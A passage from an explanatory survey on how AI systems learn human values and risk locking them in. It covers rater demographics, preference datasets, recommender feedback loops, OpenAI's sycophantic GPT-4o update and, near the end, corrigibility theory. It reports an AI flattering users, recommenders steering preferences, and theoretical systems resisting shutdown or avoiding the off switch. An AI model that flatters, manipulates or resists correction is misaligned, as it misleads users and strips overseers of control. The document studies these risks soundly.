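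However, arguing against people's views does not simulate lock-in well, because a locked-in system keeps people's views the same. Testing for that would require giving people assistants fitted to their earlier opinions, on a subject where other people's opinions were changing, and measuring whether the users' opinions changed less. These users would have less reason to suspect their assistants than the users in this study had, because the assistants would mostly agree with them.

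An assistant may also affect people without taking sides. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model had personal information about them came to seek advice and share information differently from the rest. If a company then trained its next model on their feedback, that model would learn from habits the company's own product had helped form.

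*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tests one step of such a loop. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed, and their own judgements became more biased. People have little reason to defend a judgement about the mood of 12 faces, though, and may be much slower to change their views on how much children owe their parents.

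## Surveys of whose values the data represent

When OpenAI and Anthropic hired people to rate answers for their early assistants, they looked for good workers and did not try to represent the public. Both companies published unusually detailed descriptions of the people they hired.

### The raters behind the early assistants

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to Ouyang and colleagues, candidates had to rank answers and flag sensitive text much as the researchers did, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. For legal reasons the company couldn't hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive topics.

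Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. The model therefore learned from people of several nationalities, but their judgements were probably drawn towards the researchers' own, because the researchers had chosen people who agreed with them, wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

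The instructions alone could change what counted as the better answer. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model fitted to some contractors could predict the choices of others. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups used for training. The drop is small, especially as two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so the result provides little evidence about people who would have failed it.

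Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company recruited workers living in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others through Upwork. They talked with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The company told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It kept working with those whose conversations were varied and well written, and did not select them for agreeing with its researchers. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

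Of the 115 general workers who reported their demographics, 82% were white and one was Hispanic, in a country where about one person in five is Hispanic. Of the 28 workers Anthropic chose for their writing, 68% were white and one was Hispanic. The workers' judgements have remained in use longer than the assistant they were collected for. Le and colleagues used the Anthropic Helpful dataset, which comes from this project, in their 2026 tests of reward models.

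A count of raters can also exaggerate how many people's judgements matter. When Anthropic looked for its most productive workers, it found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI model that searched the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data and that the top five provided around half. A standard way to adjust for this is to square each person's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. If those five gave 10% each and the other 51 split the rest equally, the result is

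1 / (5 × 0.10² + 51 × 0.0098²) ≈ 18

The 56 contractors therefore carried the weight of at most about 18 equal contributors.

Other projects of the period had similar imbalances. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the people who compared summaries for OpenAI were more likely to be white and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) says its crowdworkers included too many people aged 25 to 34 and might not reflect the users of its chatbot.

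### What companies disclose now

Outsiders know less about the raters behind current models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment of AI developers, found that companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their main models. Developers of open models and companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average. Raters' judgements are only one kind of training data, so the finding does not show what any particular company reveals about its raters.

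Meta has published much more about one group of annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, an open dataset of comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta hired them through a labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. But it released the data for research, and these annotators may not be the people who rate answers for Meta's own products.

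Even full disclosure of who the raters were would no longer fully show whose values the data represent. Some preference data comes from other models, as in UltraFeedback, and Anthropic has trained Claude on answers that Claude rewrote to fit the company's constitution. In such cases it matters who wrote the document and whose judgements shaped the model that applied it.

### PRISM

To study disagreement, researchers need to know who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a paid-research website. They matched the samples from Britain and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas by country so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.

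Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. They then had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with their favourite. The study used 21 models and gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

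The models' ranking depended on who was judging. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, one Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Some of this is chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People also chose their own subjects, so a model might do badly in one region because people there asked about something it handled poorly. But when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, or something very close to it, they still differed in which answers they liked.

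Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men generally chose worse for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everybody. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white.

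No choice would have satisfied everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's sample is still narrow in some respects. All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues collected all the data in the month from 22 November 2023.

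### Community Alignment

Before collecting their dataset, Zhang and colleagues commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the five countries. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them in their own language and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two answers expressed opposite values, a third was balanced and the fourth was Llama's usual reply.

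The opposing values came from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's analysis of the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to "secular-rational" ones. For instance, an assistant could tell someone struggling with a loss that their faith can support them, or that healing takes time. The other scale runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

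Zhang and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 1 on both scales, based on their answers. The most common scores were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number of people fell into each of the four corners. Nearly all of the 21 language models they tested fell into the corner with secular-rational and self-expression values when they answered in English. Only 41% of people had scores at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

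The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the requests were divided evenly between the scales, each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the two opposites and the balanced answer would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle, so two people with identical values could end up in different corners. Chance does not explain why all the models lean the same way, but a GPT-4o judge placed them on the scales, and it matched the intended labels only 80–91% of the time.

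Better recruitment of raters can't solve the problem this uniformity creates. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, the set included one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. Bhatia and colleagues had found the same weakness in standard comparisons, where both answers tend to take the same side.

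Zhang and colleagues showed the effect on training using the requests from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best fitted a given value, and the team fine-tuned Llama models on those picks. When the judge chose from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, fine-tuning hardly moved Llama towards the chosen value. The team then asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". After fine-tuning on picks from these, Llama beat the original model on the chosen value about 70–90% of the time. No people took part in this experiment, and the same judge supplied the labels and graded the results. The experiment does show that a dataset can have varied raters and still carry little information about how their values differ.

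The Community Alignment dataset uses this way of writing answers. The table compares it with PRISM and with Anthropic's early data.

| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

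The full set of 3,603 raters is less representative than the YouGov sample because it consists of workers on a labelling platform. Even the balanced subsets do not match their countries' populations in education or region.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest survey of this kind, used an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Players chose who would die by deciding whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

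Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any.

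Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The third, which MIT News calls "southern", includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the eastern cluster and strongest in the southern one.

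The survey's size does not make its sample representative. Anyone who came across the website could take part, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. People who enjoy an online game about self-driving cars may resemble each other more than they resemble other people in their own countries, so the survey may understate how much countries differ. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* used three classic dilemmas about a runaway railway car and required at least 200 complete responses from each country, but its 70,000 participants were visitors to the same website.

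Even a perfect survey would not settle what a self-driving car should do. In 2017 a German government commission said that such cars must not distinguish between people by age. The public turned out to have a strong preference for saving children, so a system that learned its values from the public's decisions would break the commission's rule.

### An audit of seven reward models

None of these surveys measures whose opinions end up in a reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers different groups gave to the same questions. Most of the comparison used 493 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, with respondents sorted into 60 groups by features such as age, income, religion and party. A second part used PRISM.

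The method treats the model as if it were a population answering a survey. For each question, the reward model scores every possible answer. The Boltzmann rule, with β set to 1, then converts the scores into shares, and the audit measures how far these shares are from a group's real answers. For answers with a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. Then

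agreement = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

averaged over all questions. Suppose that 60% of a group agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 20% disagree, while the model's shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. To match them, 40% of the answers must move two steps, an average of 0.8. The largest possible distance is 2, so agreement is 0.6.

The choice of model made the most difference to the overall level. Compared with all PRISM respondents together, agreement ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for one called Pythia-7B. (PRISM's answers have no natural order, so this part used a different distance.)

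These levels depend partly on how widely a model spreads its scores. If two answers score 0 and 0.2, their shares are 45% and 55%. If they score 0 and 2, the shares are 12% and 88%, although the model prefers the same answer in both cases. A model whose scores are close together can therefore seem to agree fairly well with any divided population.

Elle considers the order of the groups more informative. On the Pew questions, the seven models tended to agree most, and least, with the same groups. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They agreed less with some religious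 groups and with people at the political extremes.

This result is surprising if reward models simply absorb their raters' opinions, since the raters whom companies have described were mostly well educated. The base models may be responsible, as Christian and colleagues' work would suggest. Or most of the models may spread their shares fairly evenly, which would place any group with one-sided opinions far from all of them. The seven models are also not fully independent, because three come from the same project, OpenAssistant.

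Prompting did not remove the bias. Elle tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a certain group, or a question and answer that revealed the group. The effects were small, and most models agreed with the target group more without these additions. On a test of stereotypes, these prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

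All seven are older models, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Newer reward models may follow such prompts better or favour different groups.

The audit scored ready-made survey answers, so it does not show that any assistant imposes one group's views on another. A reward model may also score an answer highly because it suits an assistant, regardless of what its raters believe. An assistant trained with that model might avoid giving opinions, and users might ignore any it did give. Not everybody wants an assistant that shares their views. When Kirk and colleagues asked people how important it was for an AI system to reflect their values, the average answer was 54 out of 100, and people differed widely. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89.

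### Values that change over decades

PRISM took a month to collect, and the kidney experiments followed people for about a week. Opinion polls that repeat the same question for decades give a better idea of how quickly a fitted model could become outdated.

Gallup, an American polling company, began asking in 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. That year 27% of Americans said yes and 68% said no. In 2023, 71% said yes and 28% said no.

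If a Bradley–Terry model were fitted to the 1996 answers, leaving out people with no opinion, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" would be ln(27/68), or −0.92. For 2023 it would be ln(71/28), or +0.93, so the learned preference would be almost exactly reversed. The table gives the share of people whose answer the model would get right if it always predicted the higher-scoring one. It also gives the average penalty used in fitting, −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to a person's actual answer.

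| Model | Tested on | Correct predictions | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted in 1996 | 1996 answers | 72% | 0.60 |
| Fitted in 1996 | 2023 answers | 28% | 1.00 |
| Fitted in 2023 | 2023 answers | 72% | 0.60 |
| Gives both answers 50% | Either year | 50% | 0.69 |

By 2023 the old model would do worse than one that had learned nothing. Its error rate would have risen by 43 percentage points, the same as the net change in opinion.

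Support rose by 44 points in 27 years, or about 1.6 points a year, so a model refitted each year to new answers would rarely have been off by more than a few points.

Gallup interviews different people each time, so its figures combine individuals changing their minds with younger generations replacing older ones. A company serving the whole population has to keep up with both kinds of change, but an assistant with one user only has to notice when she changes her mind. The polls also can't show what would have happened if Americans had spent those years consulting assistants fitted to the opinions of 1996. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, such assistants would have slowed the change.

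Public opinion can also reverse direction. According to Gallup, support for the death penalty for murder rose from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, then fell to 53% in 2024. A model fitted to opinion in 1966 would have been much further from public opinion in 1994 than in 2024, and a developer who tried to anticipate later opinion by extending the trend up to 1994 would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

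## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots in use

Polls record changes in opinion, but not what part AI systems played in them. To find that out, researchers need records of people using such systems, and the longest records come from recommender systems. These choose which posts or videos a person sees by predicting what she will click on, watch or reply to. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. Such a platform uses people's behaviour to infer what they want, on a very large scale.

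### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one in a study of 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They asked participants about all of these tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. Everyone judged tweets from both timelines, so differences between the people who use each one can't explain the results.

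The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards a rival political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform.

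In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a platform that treats engagement as a sign of what people want may have assumed the wrong planner. But people may also understate in surveys how much they want angry posts. The audit shows that the two measures give different results for political tweets, but not which is more accurate.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person rated highest in the survey. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it had the drawback of containing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with more civil posts to choose from might do better.

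The audit covers a single moment for each person, so it can't show whether the ranking changed what anyone wanted. It may also understate the ranking's influence, because people start following accounts that earlier rankings showed them.

### Simulated users whose preferences move

Platforms record clicks, not preferences, so it is hard for them to tell whether a user's preferences have changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate such changes before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how the same users' preferences would change under the new system. They tested the method on simulated users, because only a simulation provides true preferences to compare with the estimates.

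Each simulated user's preference is a direction, like a compass bearing, and she values an item more the closer its direction is to hers. She chooses among the items on offer by the Boltzmann rule. Her preference gradually shifts towards preferences she expects the system to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users more predictable when their preferences point in some directions than in others. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it gains by steering preferences towards the more predictable directions.

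The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, scored in three ways. The last column is scored by the preferences users would have developed if the system had shown them random items.

| Recommender | By their preferences at the time | By their initial preferences | By their preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
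| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead and counts all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its results scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The one that considered only the next choice also shifted users' preferences, though less. Counting all three scores reduced engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to where they began. This method worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on the model learned from records instead of on the simulated users.

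A standard learning algorithm can therefore find and exploit the kind of incentive that Bob's recommender had. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewards the algorithm for changing people. They say nobody has yet measured how much such manipulative influence occurs in practice, and they can't guarantee that the method would work on real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs.

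### Echo chambers

Research on real users has produced mixed findings, partly because "echo chamber" has two meanings. Some studies measure what a platform recommends, to test whether it shows people mostly what they agree with. Others measure what users believe, to test whether seeing such content hardens their opinions.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied recommendations. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One bot then watched what the person had watched next, and the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for instance by always taking the first video in the sidebar. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos than the real person had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched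 a lot of far-right material. (Those people had probably been using YouTube's recommendations for years, so their own choices may already have reflected them.)

The same team measured how long YouTube takes to correct an outdated target. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those for someone who had never watched far-right channels. In Tomašev and colleagues' formula for a running estimate, losing 95% of an old preference in 30 updates corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.1. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage further but made no difference to the sidebar.

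This is fast enough to keep up with most changes of mind. But a bot switches when it is programmed to, while a person whose taste the recommendations had shaped might, like Bob, never switch.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations polarize people's opinions. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they manipulated the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe, and found only limited effects. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments can't show what years of such recommendations would do.

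A longer experiment found that the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people had been using. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policies and current events. For example, 25% of them described the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

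Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had not. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching their ranking off.

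Such persistence resembles lock-in, because an influence on people may outlast the system that produced it. But the experiment didn't switch the ranking on and then off for the same people. Those who began on the ranked feed had mostly kept X's default setting, and they may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Opinions might also take more than seven weeks to return, and anyone can stop following an account. The ranking raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for everyone else, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an echo chamber, although Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

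### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot makers also train on users' reactions, and OpenAI has described a case in which this went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

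A click of this kind records one user's immediate reaction to one answer, and users who don't click contribute nothing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that using the clicks was one of several changes, including changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data, that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

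A made-up example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on clicks. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and clicks 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

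Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company decided to rely on the users' response and release the update. It had judged that response by thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model, so the trial missed much the same problems as the new training signal.

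By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI reversed the update within days, which is evidence against lock-in in this case. It still had the old model, and the change was sudden enough for people to notice. Slower changes might be harder to catch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if each had made the model a little more flattering, users might have grown used to it. The update had also done well in its trial, so a company that relied on trial data alone might have kept it.

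The case also involved a distribution shift. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery matters more when someone is asking about leaving a marriage than when they need help with a spreadsheet. All of this comes from the company's own account, which gives no figures for the weights of the signals or the increase in sycophancy.

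### A search for collective lock-in in chat logs

Qiu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about trust between users and an AI adviser, also searched WildChat for signs of collective lock-in. The dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They reasoned that if people and AI systems reinforce each other's ideas, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied, and that this loss of variety should speed up when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

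A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged more than five million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad categories near the root. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues considered random pairs of concepts from people's messages and found the smallest branch containing both. If the tree has N concepts and that branch has n, then

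diversity = 1 − log(average of N / n) / log N

Unrelated concepts meet only at the root, where n = N, so a set of unrelated concepts scores 1. If every message mentions the same concept, the score is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, a set scores 0.5 if every pair meets at a branch containing 1,000 concepts.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one topic accounts for a tenth of all mentions in that tree and everything else is unrelated. Then 1% of pairs consist of the same concept twice, the average of N / n is about 10,000, and the score drops from 1 to 0.33. A big news story could therefore greatly lower the score without changing anyone's opinion.

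Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have moved different kinds of work to different models, but the researchers doubt that this explains the large difference in value-laden concepts.

Since a trend over a year can have many causes, they also used a regression kink design, which looks for an abrupt change of slope at a known date. They fitted one curve to the data from before each update and another to the data from after it, then compared the slopes at the date of the update. If diversity had been rising by 0.002 a week and then began to fall by 0.001 a week, the kink would be −0.003. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, would change the slope slowly, so an abrupt change at the update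 is evidence that the update caused it.

The data covered two updates to GPT-3.5 and one to GPT-4, and the trend in the main measure of diversity bent downwards at all three. Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with five variations on that measure, some using other definitions of diversity and some using a wider set of concepts. At the later GPT-3.5 update, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and for one of those four the estimated change was upward.

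The bends might have come from new users who arrived after an update and talked about different topics. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for time, language and each person's habits. All six measures fell as a person went through more updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07), and one of the other measures barely changed. The six measures describe largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies.

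Even a clear bend would not show that a feedback loop caused it. A new version answers differently, and people will ask it different things if it is better at programming or more reluctant to discuss politics. Something else that happened in the same week may also have caused the bend. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so Qiu and colleagues have to assume it resembles the conversations in WildChat. They call their results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why diversity drops after updates.

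The measure also captures what people talk about rather than what they think. If 500 users argue for abortion rights and 500 argue against them, the score is low because all 1,000 mention the same concept, even though the two groups disagree. The score would rise if users came to agree on every moral question but discussed a wider range of questions. Less diversity is at most an early sign of lock-in, and the WildChat analysis did not test whether people's views would withstand later disagreement.

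Qiu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a loss of diversity across groups of people who write or develop ideas with language models. Similar writing does not necessarily mean similar values. A person can accept a chatbot's wording for a cover letter without changing her views, and she may return to her usual style when she stops using the chatbot. But the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people sometimes adopt an opinion along with the wording.

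Companies that run chatbots are in the best position to learn more, because they could randomly vary what users receive and follow those users for months. Qiu and colleagues recommend such experiments, and suggest that outside researchers could run their own with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

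## Tests of methods for keeping learned values open to revision

A company that found signs of lock-in would still need a way to change what its systems had learned, and retraining on new judgements may not be enough. Researchers have proposed other methods, such as making a system less sure of its goal or letting more people help set that goal. They have tested some of these methods on people or AI models, but have only argued for others.

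### Uncertainty about the goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2016, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This is the formal version of Russell's assistance games. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the two take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The robot doesn't know which shape the person wants, and revises its guess after seeing whether she puts a block on top or to the side. How much it should change its guess depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other shape, so the robot also needs a model of how she chooses.

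*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. An assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her could be anywhere between −40 and 60, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she refuses in the 40% of cases where the value is negative, which gives 0. She accepts in the other 60%, where the value averages 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so the assistant does better by letting her stop it.

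Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the robot never loses by waiting for the person's decision if she always decides correctly. It gains by waiting whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

However, the gain shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, and also when people answer wrongly or the assistant mishears them. If a share ε of answers is wrong in the hotel example, asking is worth 18 − 26 × ε, because wrong answers block some good bookings and allow some bad ones. The table compares this assistant with two more confident ones.

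| Range of values the assistant considers possible | Book without asking | Ask first, no wrong answers | Share of wrong answers above which asking does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The last assistant would attribute any refusal to a mistake. Letting an assistant hear the user's answer without requiring it to comply doesn't help either. Neth points out that at an error rate of 2%, the second assistant would book the hotel whatever it heard. Asking also takes up the user's time, and in the second row it is no longer worthwhile if the interruption lowers the value to her by more than 0.5. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists the burden of asking among the assumptions on which the result depends, along with the person's rationality and the game lasting only one round.

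A machine is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off. But an assistant's confidence is a problem if it rests on out-of-date evidence. If an assistant has watched someone book large hotels for ten years and she now prefers small ones, it will take her first refusal of a large hotel for a mistake. An assistant that expected people to change could become less certain of her preferences as its data aged, which would give it a reason to ask her again.

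### Confidence in a wrong model

A system's uncertainty about human values protects people only if it considers the true values possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. People know the risky action's value and can advise the system. One system in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it takes the possible values of the risky action to be 2 and 54. It still learns from people's advice, but because both values are greater than 1, it takes the risky action against their orders. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because it values shutting down at 0. The loss of 50 occurs one time in twenty, often enough to outweigh the most that the other cases can gain.

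Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction. People can now order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. This works until the faulty system finds a way to avoid the situation in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because the systems without the error then shut themselves down too. Engineers could instead give the system exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the system's reward, but not if avoiding it slightly raises the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result about systems that simply maximise expected reward.

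*Problem of fully updated deference*, from the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, argues that even a well-built system that is uncertain about people's goal may resist being switched off. Suppose the system has narrowed the goal down to two equally likely possibilities. A compromise between them would score 0.4 whichever is right. People know which is right, and would score 0.6 if they switched the system off and did the work themselves. If these were the only options, the system should prefer to be switched off. But it might do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then scoring 0.9. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

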